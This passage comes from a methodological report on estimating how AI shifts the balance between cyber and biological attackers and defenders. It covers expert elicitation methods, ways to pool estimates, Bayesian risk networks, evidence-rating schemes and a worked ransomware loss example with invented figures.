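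Defenders can offset cheaper attacks by adding independent barriers, because the effects of the barriers multiply. Adding one that stops 90 percent of otherwise successful attempts reduces *p* from 0.02 to 0.002. A second that stops 90 percent of the rest reduces it to 0.0002 and raises the minimum to $850,000, which is higher than before AI made the attack cheaper. The calculation fails if the same trick gets an attacker past both barriers, as a stolen administrator's password might.

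GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean that *p* is close to 1, because nobody was watching that network and the model didn't have to collect any money. No published study appears to have measured *p* for AI agents across a representative sample of defended companies. Anyone using the break-even model has to estimate *p* from expert judgment or from records of past attacks, which are incomplete and mostly predate these agents.

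## Structured expert elicitation

Researchers can't measure some of the quantities that determine the offense-defense balance. No trial can show how many groups would attempt a biological attack if AI made one easier. Waiting for real attacks may not settle such questions either. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that a single outcome is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. If an AI-assisted attack on a hospital fails, its chance of success could have been 5 percent or 60 percent.

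Structured expert elicitation uses specialists' estimates to fill gaps in past records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while experts on biological risk have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Even in cybersecurity, the records are incomplete.

### From a question to an estimate

The organizers first need a question with a definite answer, at least in principle, such as "What share of ransomware attempts against US hospitals with fewer than 100 beds will lock up patient records in 2027?" A question like "How much will AI help ransomware gangs?" has no definite answer.

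Elicitation questions are easy to get wrong. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The experts wanted to know how good the victim's defenses were, how well the group could use AI and how much time it had. The researchers later discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

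Lorenz and Fritz ran into a similar problem when they put questions from a ransomware study to panels of AI models playing experts. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. One question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. Rewording the question largely fixed this.

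Next, the organizers give everyone the same briefing, and each expert answers alone so that nobody starts from a colleague's number. Each expert gives a best guess, a range, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. Suppose one expert's best guess is 10 percent, with a range of 5 to 20 percent and 60 percent confidence. To compare this with a colleague's 90 percent range, an analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which gives a range of 2.5 to 25 percent.

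The experts then see one another's estimates and reasons, and revise their own. In the malware study, one expert first answered 75 percent, while everyone else answered between 25 and 35 percent. After five minutes of discussion, that expert revised the estimate to 30 percent. The last step is to pool the revised estimates.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator collects estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary, and repeats the process until the answers converge. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to dominate. But panelists may also converge because they are tired of disagreeing, so a narrow final range doesn't prove that the panel knows the answer. Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz give three to four months as typical for three rounds, and a new AI model released in that time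 could make the briefing obsolete.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) usually has two rounds and doesn't aim for agreement. Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and a formula then combines their estimates, which may still differ. Murray and colleagues used this protocol in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each question.

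The classical model, developed by the statistician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the model to study foodborne disease, describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is not yet known but will be later.

For each test question, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The two ends of the range and the median create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. For *n* questions, let *s* be the share of true values that fell in an interval and *e* the expected share. The mismatch is

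M = 2n × [sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ e)]

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The cautious expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values, so M is about 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. The overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so the intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true values. M is about 15, and the score is 0.002.

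A second score, for informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains that this score changes slowly, so a difference of a factor of two is already very noticeable. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × informativeness score

and is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if the overconfident expert is twice as informative as the cautious one, the cautious expert gets more than 99 percent of the weight.

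There is a good case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they report that performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33. That comparison is biased in the model's favor, because it used the same test questions to set the weights and judge the result. Researchers can rarely check the weights against new questions.

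### Three ways to pool the same estimates

Suppose three experts put the chance of an attack at 1, 5 and 30 percent. The simple average is 12 percent and the median is 5 percent. To get the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability *p* to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply the three odds, take the cube root and convert back:

Odds = ∛(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.4286) ≈ 0.061

Probability = 0.061 ÷ 1.061 ≈ 5.8 percent

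The table shows how each method reacts when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Experts' estimates | Simple average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 1.3% |

The simple average is right if the experts hold three incompatible theories, one of which is correct, and nobody can tell which. It also suits calculations of expected harm, because it keeps the possibility that the most worried expert is right, but one alarmist can double the result.

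The median is safer when some people may have misread the question, since one extreme answer barely moves it in a large panel. But it doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are, so if 40 percent of a panel have good reason to expect a disaster, the median may give no indication of it.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense when experts have seen the same evidence and their answers differ by random multiplicative factors, as when one expert translates "unlikely" into 1 percent and another into 5 percent. It is risky when experts give careless estimates near zero, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero regardless of the other answers.

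Cooke's model weights experts by their performance, whereas a simple average weights them equally. If the three experts had weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the pooled estimate would be 6.7 percent. No pooling rule can make up for a panel whose answers differ by a factor of 30, so researchers should publish the individual answers too.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The main elicitation on AI and biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions.

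| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), and the law would require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Going by the medians, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 89 percent.

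This estimate is more informative about the balance than a forecast of attackers' gains alone, because it includes two safeguards. But both safeguards make it harder for attackers to get help or materials, so the estimate doesn't measure how much AI could help defenders detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine.

AI met one of the conditions much sooner than the panel expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought AI would match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition, so the risk isn't necessarily 1.5 percent now. Alexander (2026) illustrates this with elections in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast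 that the economy will be bad if the party wins doesn't show that its policies would be the cause.

Similarly, if experts who expect a capability after 2030 are asked to imagine it arriving by early 2026, they must also imagine AI in general advancing faster than they expected. Part of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent may reflect that assumed faster progress.

A later survey gives another reason for caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had met the condition. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The panel was different, and the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if people generally believed that this capability raised the risk fivefold, the second estimate should have been higher.

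The two medians agree, but individual estimates varied widely. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

The same panel greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the main tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Only 5.2 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40 percent, while superforecasters predicted 16 percent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but specialists may have underestimated how hard their own routine work is for beginners.

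Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The panel put the risk at 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would thus slightly more than double the estimated risk, presumably because an attack requires more than laboratory skill.

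### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

An AI model's benchmark score on hacking puzzles doesn't show how many companies criminals will break into. Murray and colleagues' malware study piloted the use of experts to link the two. The experts saw five of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in the Cybench benchmark, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each challenge, they estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware with an AI model that could solve that challenge but none harder.

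The researchers told the experts to assume a 25 percent chance without AI. The experts then estimated 30 to 35 percent with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. AI has since passed the top of this scale, so the lower estimate is mainly of historical interest.

Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One thought many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought real malware development is messier than solving puzzles, so the model would help only a little.

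The published answers show how heavily the median can depend on who takes part. For the second-hardest challenge, the first group's final estimates were 60, 55 and 60 percent, and the second group's were 33 and 33 percent. The median of all five is 55 percent. If someone who agreed with the second group had replaced one member of the first, the median would have fallen to 33 percent, while the average would have fallen only from 48 to about 43 percent.

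*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, covered nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one type, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for this type alone, so the researchers used AI models to simulate experts for the other eight types.

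The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of gangs has no such limit. This is a problem for elicitation, because the number of attackers is one of the estimates researchers most need from experts.

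Simulated experts didn't solve this problem. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When the researchers combined these estimates, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

According to the study, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also didn't model how defenders would respond with AI, so the results estimate gross harm and don't show how the balance has shifted.

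### Expert judgment without probabilities

Many influential expert reports don't pool experts' numerical estimates. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), for example, is a rapid expert consultation, a short report meant to inform officials and companies quickly. It was meant to address how AI might shift the balance between offense and defense, among other questions, but its terms ruled out formal findings and recommendations.

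The consultation concluded that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term and may favor defenders in the longer term, if investment and coordination continue. Its stated reason is that AI can compress an attacker's work, such as searching for flaws, into fewer and faster steps, while checking alerts and installing patches still require people to coordinate carefully.

This explanation is more useful than a bare "70 percent" because readers can check whether the bottleneck still exists. If software makers found a safe way to install patches automatically, the argument would weaken. Readers couldn't learn this from a pooled probability unless the experts had also published their reasons.

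Nobody can score the judgment later, though, because "likely" might mean 60 percent to one reader and 95 percent to another, and "near term" has no end date. Readers also can't tell whether the contributors agreed or settled on wording that each could accept. The organizers could have kept the text and also asked each contributor to estimate privately, for example, the chance that small businesses will suffer more successful intrusions in 2027 than in 2025.

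The National Academies observe that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities or track how they change. Without agreed measures, it is hard to ask experts questions whose answers can later be checked.

### How well people have forecast AI

Probability estimates deserve more trust if similar estimates have proved accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that most groups had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

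Some of the errors were large. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

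Lifland and Kokotajlo, by contrast, overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), they compared events with their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The many misses Todd lists are also closer to one large mistake than to dozens of separate ones, because most of these forecasters failed to expect that the faster progress of 2024 would continue.

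These errors are about what AI can do, and they don't show that estimates of harm are too low by the same factor. Forecasters did well when they predicted that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, but they expected far too much of AI in the laboratory trial. On this thin record, people have underestimated AI's abilities while sometimes overestimating how quickly those abilities change what happens in the world.

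Forecasts of harm depend partly on forecasts of capability. Suppose a panel puts the annual risk of an attack at 1.5 percent if AI has a certain skill and 0.3 percent if it doesn't, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will have the skill by 2028. The overall estimate is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54 percent. If AI turns out to have the skill already, the 0.54 percent is out of date, but the two conditional estimates may still be sound. Analysts should therefore ask experts about capability and harm separately, so that they can update one estimate without discarding the other.

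### Who is on the panel and what they have read

Elicitation panels are rarely representative of experts on a subject. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the ransomware study, and nine took part. The biological study recruited partly from workshops on AI and biosecurity and from think tanks that work on biological threats. People who think a danger is exaggerated may be less likely to attend such workshops or build a career on preventing it.

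The choice of experts also depends on the quantity being estimated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends including specialists in biological weapons, who can judge whether an attack is realistic, and people who work in biodefense. A panel of only attack experts will probably know much less about what hospitals and public health agencies can do.

Experts who have read the same reports will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation *r*, the panel's average is only as precise as that of

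n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent experts. With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. The briefing can add to the problem. Everyone in the malware study started from the same 25 percent baseline, so if the true figure was 10 percent, all the estimates were probably too high, however well the experts agreed.

Simulated experts have even more in common than human experts. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one AI model several expert roles, its answers differed between roles by an average of only 0.5 percentage points after a round of feedback. Different models playing the same role differed by 4.4 points. A panel of five roles played by one model therefore provides closer to one independent opinion than five.

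### Testing experts on events that have not happened

Cooke's test questions could show which experts deserve more weight, but good questions are scarce for unprecedented attacks, and the attacks themselves are too rare to test experts' forecasts. If one expert puts the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 3 percent, a year without one gives little reason to prefer the first expert, since both thought that outcome by far the more likely. It would take almost a century without such an epidemic to reject an annual estimate of 3 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

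Researchers can instead test how well experts predict steps toward an attack. Parry and colleagues scored their panel on 12 questions with known outcomes and analyzed the most accurate fifth separately. Before they saw the trial's results, these 15 people gave a median estimate of 0.18 percent for outbreak risk, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel. But the middle half of their answers still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, so selecting the best forecasters did not resolve the disagreement. People who correctly predict how many students can grow cells may also be no better than others at estimating how many terrorists would want to.

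Test questions are easier to find for cyberattack and fraud. Organizers could ask what share of a given month's serious software flaws hospitals will patch within 30 days, or how many AI-written phishing emails will get past analysts in an upcoming trial. They could then ask the same experts for the chance that an attack succeeds in each cell of the four-cell design. None of the elicitations described here covered all four cells, so none directly estimated how AI shifts the balance.

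## Combining the results into one judgment

Each method measures a different part of the problem, so none can show on its own how much AI has changed the harm in a whole domain.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uplift trial | How much AI changes what similar people achieve on a set task | How many people would attack, or what defenders would do about it |
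| Defender uplift trial | How much AI changes the share of attacks that defenders miss | Whether real organizations would adopt the tool, or how attackers would adapt |
| Paired uplift study | AI's net effect on the chance that an attack gets through | How many attacks there will be, or what each will cost |
| Live exercise | That an attack or defense is possible, and how long it takes | How often it would work on other systems |
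| Wargame | How people's decisions change when the rules give them AI | How likely attacks are to work, because the designers decide that |
| Cost model | Which targets become worth attacking as costs fall | Success rates and costs that nobody has measured |
| Structured expert elicitation | What informed people believe about quantities nobody can measure, and how far they disagree | Whether they are right |

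An analyst can often fill a gap in one row with a result from another. For example, a paired study can supply the chance that an attack succeeds, and experts can estimate how many people will try. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* fits such pieces together with a formula for the expected harm from one type of attack:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success

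AI can change any of the three terms, and its overall effect is the product of the three changes. Only the chance of success bears directly on the offense-defense balance. The analyst needs the other two terms to estimate damage from the balance.

### A procedure

1. State the question, including the attacker, target, outcome, period and AI system. Say what the comparison is, such as no AI or last year's AI.
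2. Write expected harm as attempts × success × loss.
3. Assign each study to the term it informs. Trials and live exercises inform the chance of success. Wargames, cost models and elicitation can inform the number of attempts, and incident records can inform the loss.
4. Widen each study's range to allow for differences between its people, systems and AI models and the ones in the question.
5. Multiply the terms, carrying the uncertainty in each one through to the result.
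6. Find out which term contributes most to the result and which contributes most to its uncertainty.
7. Give the estimate an expiry date.

The third step takes more care than it seems to, because researchers use "uplift" for different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that a RAND paper uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model. Improvements between versions don't belong in the success term, because they don't measure what people achieve with the model.

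### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how much AI will multiply ransomware losses at its country's small hospitals in 2027, compared with a year in which nobody had AI. The numbers here are invented. Without AI, criminals would make 1,000 attempts, 2 percent would succeed, and each success would cost $500,000, for a total of $10 million.

| Term | AI multiplies it by | 95 percent range | Source |
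|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2 | 1 to 4 | Expert elicitation |
| Success | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.4 | Paired trials of attackers and defenders |
| Loss | 1 | 0.75 to 1.33 | Records of past incidents |

The success multiplier is the one from the earlier example of paired trials, in which AI made attackers 1.5 times as successful and cut defenders' failures by a fifth. Suppose the trials themselves gave a range of 0.8 to 1.8, which is a factor of 1.5 in either direction. That range covers only chance variation among the participants. The attackers in the trials were students, the test network was simpler than a hospital's, and better models have come out since. The analyst judges that these differences could change the multiplier by another factor of 1.75 in either direction. Independent errors of this kind combine through the squares of their logarithms:

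√[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.75)²] ≈ 0.69

This corresponds to a factor of 2, so the wider range is 0.6 to 2.4. The 1.75 is a judgment that cannot be measured in a trial, and the analyst should publish it separately so that others can substitute their own. If the analyst has good reason to think the trials were biased in a particular direction, the central estimate should move too.

The three multipliers give 2 × 1.2 × 1 = 2.4, so expected losses rise from $10 million to $24 million. To get a range, the analyst can treat the terms as independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The calculation is the same as before:

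√[(ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.33)²] ≈ 1.02

This corresponds to a factor of about 2.78. Dividing and multiplying 2.4 by 2.78 gives a range of about 0.86 to 6.7, or $8.6 million to $67 million.

The range includes values below 1, so AI could reduce the losses, but the probability that it will increase them is about 95 percent. Most of that confidence comes from the expected growth in attempts. The probability that AI raises the chance of an attempt succeeding is only about 70 percent, so the ministry has much weaker grounds for saying that the balance has shifted toward offense than for expecting greater losses.

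The 2.4 figure is a median. The average is higher, about 2.7, because a few very bad possibilities raise it. A ministry setting aside money for losses should use the average.

### Which term drives the answer

The number of attempts accounts for about 46 percent of the variance in the result, the chance of success for another 46 percent and loss for 8 percent. Each share is the square of that term's logarithm in the last calculation, divided by the sum of the squares. But the doubling of attempts accounts for 79 percent of the 2.4-fold increase itself, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the higher chance of success accounts for 21 percent.

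No trial measures the number of attempts, so larger trials can't reduce the uncertainty about it. They may not help much with the success term either. If the researchers recruited four times as many participants, the trials' own margin would shrink from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.22, but the allowance for different people, systems and models would still be 1.75. The final range would narrow only from 0.86–6.7 to 0.92–6.3. The ministry would probably learn more from repeating the trials with a current model on a copy of a real hospital network, since this could justify a smaller allowance.

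Better information about attempts is harder to get, but possible. Investigators could track how many ransomware gangs are active, and AI companies could report how many accounts they close for trying to hack hospitals. Both counts would be incomplete, but even a rough count that narrowed the range for attempts from 1–4 to 1.4–2.8 would raise the lower end of the final range to just above 1.

### Choosing an expiry date

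*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build models of AI risk. The participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that updates should follow changes in the evidence and not only a fixed schedule. An update could follow an event such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption.

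The ministry's estimate could therefore expire at the end of June 2027, or earlier if anyone releases a downloadable model that can break into a defended hospital network. June is a reasonable limit because AISI found that downloadable models lag closed ones by four to seven months.

Some parts of an estimate also go out of date faster than others. A new model could make the success multiplier obsolete immediately, while the cost of closing a hospital for a week changes slowly. An analyst who has recorded the source and date of each number can replace one without redoing the whole estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly recommends tracking the assumption and evidence behind each number.

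### When the terms are correlated

Errors in the estimates for attempts and success are probably correlated, although the example treated them as independent. If AI turns out to be better at hacking than expected, more attacks will succeed, and the news will probably attract more attackers, so both multipliers would be higher than estimated. The correlation could also be negative, because an easy-to-use tool may attract thousands of beginners who usually fail.

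If attempts and success have a correlation of *r*, the analyst adds 2 × r × ln 2 × ln 2 to the sum under the square root. This changes the range but leaves the median at 2.4.

| Correlation between attempts and success | 95 percent range for harm | Probability that harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.1 to 5.1 | 99% |
| 0 | 0.86 to 6.7 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 to 8.2 | 92% |

The direction of the effect appears settled if the correlation is negative, but a positive correlation makes the direction less certain than before and the worst plausible outcome worse. Nobody has measured this correlation, so the analyst should show the result for several values.

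The number of correlations to estimate grows quickly as a risk model gets more detailed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that five quantities have ten pairwise correlations, while ten have 45. Most current risk models assume the quantities are independent, which the paper describes as rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from antivirus programs. The growth in correlations is a strong argument for using few quantities, because an analyst can think carefully about three correlations but will probably guess at 45.

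### Published models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues built the most developed model of this kind, which covers nine types of cyberattack. It splits the number of attempts per year into the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes. It also splits the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods with 14 categories, such as getting into a network and stealing passwords. Every included step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole attack works is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the previous step succeeded.

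The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities affect which others. Scores on two hacking benchmarks feed into the estimates for the steps. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of sets of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values in each set. Each set uses only one expert's estimates, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to be very successful, and mixing different experts' estimates would lose that connection.

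Across the nine types of attack, no single factor explained most of AI's effect, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. These results come mainly from AI models playing experts, so they are better evidence about how such a model behaves than about crime.

In the model, AI at the level of late 2025 had the surprising effect of reducing the expected harm from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline. Suppose the baseline's central estimate for some quantity is 10, with a lognormal range of 1 to 100. The average is about 20, because the high values pull it up. If the central estimate with AI is also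 10 but the range is 8 to 12, the average is about 10, so AI appears to have halved the quantity even though the central estimate hasn't changed. Analysts should therefore check whether a result comes from the estimates themselves or from the width of their ranges.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds a multiplier for how a company releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, less than 1 for one with restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for one that people can download and modify. This helps a developer choose between release plans. But the paper's values for the multiplier, the success rates and the number of attacks are illustrative assumptions.

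Its baseline also shows how little analysts know about harm from cybercrime, even before they consider AI. The paper estimates the world's yearly losses at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The baseline cancels out when analysts estimate how many times AI multiplies the harm, but it matters when a regulator wants to know whether the increase exceeds a fixed amount, such as $1 billion.

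### What a Bayesian network adds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for deciding when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. In its phishing example, one node is the increase in phishing caused by AI, which has four possible levels. The probability of each level could depend on other nodes, such as how easy it is to get AI tools that help attackers and how well companies detect fraudulent messages. Because defenses can have their own nodes, the network can represent both attack and defense, which the model by Murray and colleagues doesn't do in detail.

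A network can also handle correlation by giving two quantities a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that next year's AI is strong or weak. Strong AI would triple attempts and multiply the success rate by 1.8, while weak AI would leave attempts unchanged and multiply the success rate by 0.6. On average, attempts double and the success rate rises 1.2-fold, as in the ministry's example. Expected harm triples, since the average of 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 is 3. Multiplying the two averages gives only 2.4 because it ignores that attempts and the success rate are both higher when AI is strong.

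The network can also combine experts' estimates with data. The modeler treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a test of a certain size. Suppose experts think that 20 percent of employees will click on a link in an AI-written email, and the modeler gives this estimate the same weight as a test on 50 employees. The estimate then counts as 10 clicks among 50 employees. If a real test finds 40 clicks among 100 employees, the new estimate is 50 out of 150, or 33 percent. Anyone who thinks the experts deserve less weight can replace the 50 employees with a smaller number and see how the new estimate changes.

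However, the method needs many probabilities. If a node has four levels and depends on three others with four levels each, there are 64 combinations. Each combination needs three probabilities (the fourth follows from them), so the node needs 192. If it depends on five others instead of three, it needs 3,072. Nobody has enough data to calculate that many, and no expert would have the patience to estimate them.

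Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers responding to a new defense, defenders responding to the new attack, and so on. A modeler can add a separate set of nodes for each month, but this again multiplies the number of estimates. For most questions about the balance, a small network with one or two common causes probably makes better use of the available evidence than a large one.

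### Rating the evidence

Some researchers prefer to rate the evidence without calculating a total. Many groups that write medical treatment guidelines do this with a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, or patients and treatments that differ from the ones in question. They can also raise it, for instance when the effect is very large.

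Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how this could work for AI. The trial's rating would start at high as evidence about whether the chatbots of mid-2025 helped novices complete the main tasks, then drop to moderate or low because the result was so imprecise. The rating would drop further if the trial were used as evidence about whether today's AI helps terrorists, since both the people and the AI models are different. The same trial can therefore deserve two ratings, so readers need to know which question each rating applies to.

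GRADE fits some of the evidence on AI badly. For example, a reviewer might rate an AI agent's takeover of a test network "low certainty" because the test had no control group. That rating would be right for estimating how often real attacks succeed, but it would understate how well the test shows what AI can do.

On a scale designed for cybersecurity, Guo and colleagues rate AI's effect on each step of attack and defense by where people have seen it: nowhere, only in research papers, in a few real cases, or in large-scale use. This makes it easy to see where AI has moved from research into crime. But the scale measures how widespread a use is, and a widespread use may have little effect on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The ratings may also understate AI's effect on the earlier steps of an attack because, as the paper explains, most reports of AI-assisted attacks describe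 only the final damage.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is closer to the harm formula. It considers how wars other than those between great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism, and rates the number of attempts, the chance of success and the severity separately. For attacks planned with AI's help, it rates increases in attempts and in the chance of success as "likely or probable" (roughly 55 to 75 percent in the UK government's standard terms for probability), and an increase in severity as a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50 percent). It reports moderate confidence in these ratings.

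Probability terms with fixed definitions avoid the confusion that an undefined "likely" can cause, but they give only the probability that each quantity will increase, not the size of the increase. Harm would be "likely" to increase whether attempts rose by 1 percent or tenfold.

Developers often use another kind of structured argument, the safety case. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and setting. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't help amateurs break into hospitals because the model fails at a necessary step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats safety cases and risk models as complementary, since a safety case can cite a risk model's results. On its own, a safety case for one company's model can't show which side AI favors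 across a domain, because criminals may use a different model.

### Comparing methods with different biases

Epidemiologists often study a question with several methods that are likely to be wrong in different ways, an approach called triangulation. If the methods agree, a flaw in one of them is less likely to have produced the result.

Suppose researchers want to know how much AI improves criminals' chances of breaking into company networks. A trial in which students use a chatbot with safeguards probably gives too low an estimate, while a test of AI agents on an undefended network probably gives one that is too high. If the students still improve a great deal, the trial's bias is unlikely to explain the result. The test's bias is equally unlikely to explain why agents failed on a network with no defenders. The results are difficult to combine when students hardly improve and agents succeed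 every time, because the true effect could be almost anywhere between the two estimates.

Results from two methods can serve as a range around the true value only if researchers keep everything else the same. In late 2025, RAND's participants gained little from AI on most of its hacking challenges, and the following April, AI agents solved all of the challenges. That difference reflects several months of progress in AI as well as the biases of the two methods, so the two results don't form such a range.

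Whether models agree on which defenses to choose may matter more than whether they agree on the size of the losses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank defenses in the same order. If one model predicts $20 million in losses and another $200 million, but both show backups preventing more damage than staff training, a hospital with money for only one can choose backups without knowing which estimate is right.

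### Narrative reviews

Most official assessments of AI risk combine evidence in prose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), for example, wrote the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* with a team of more than 30 people and guidance from over 100 experts. Specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations then commented on a full draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups.

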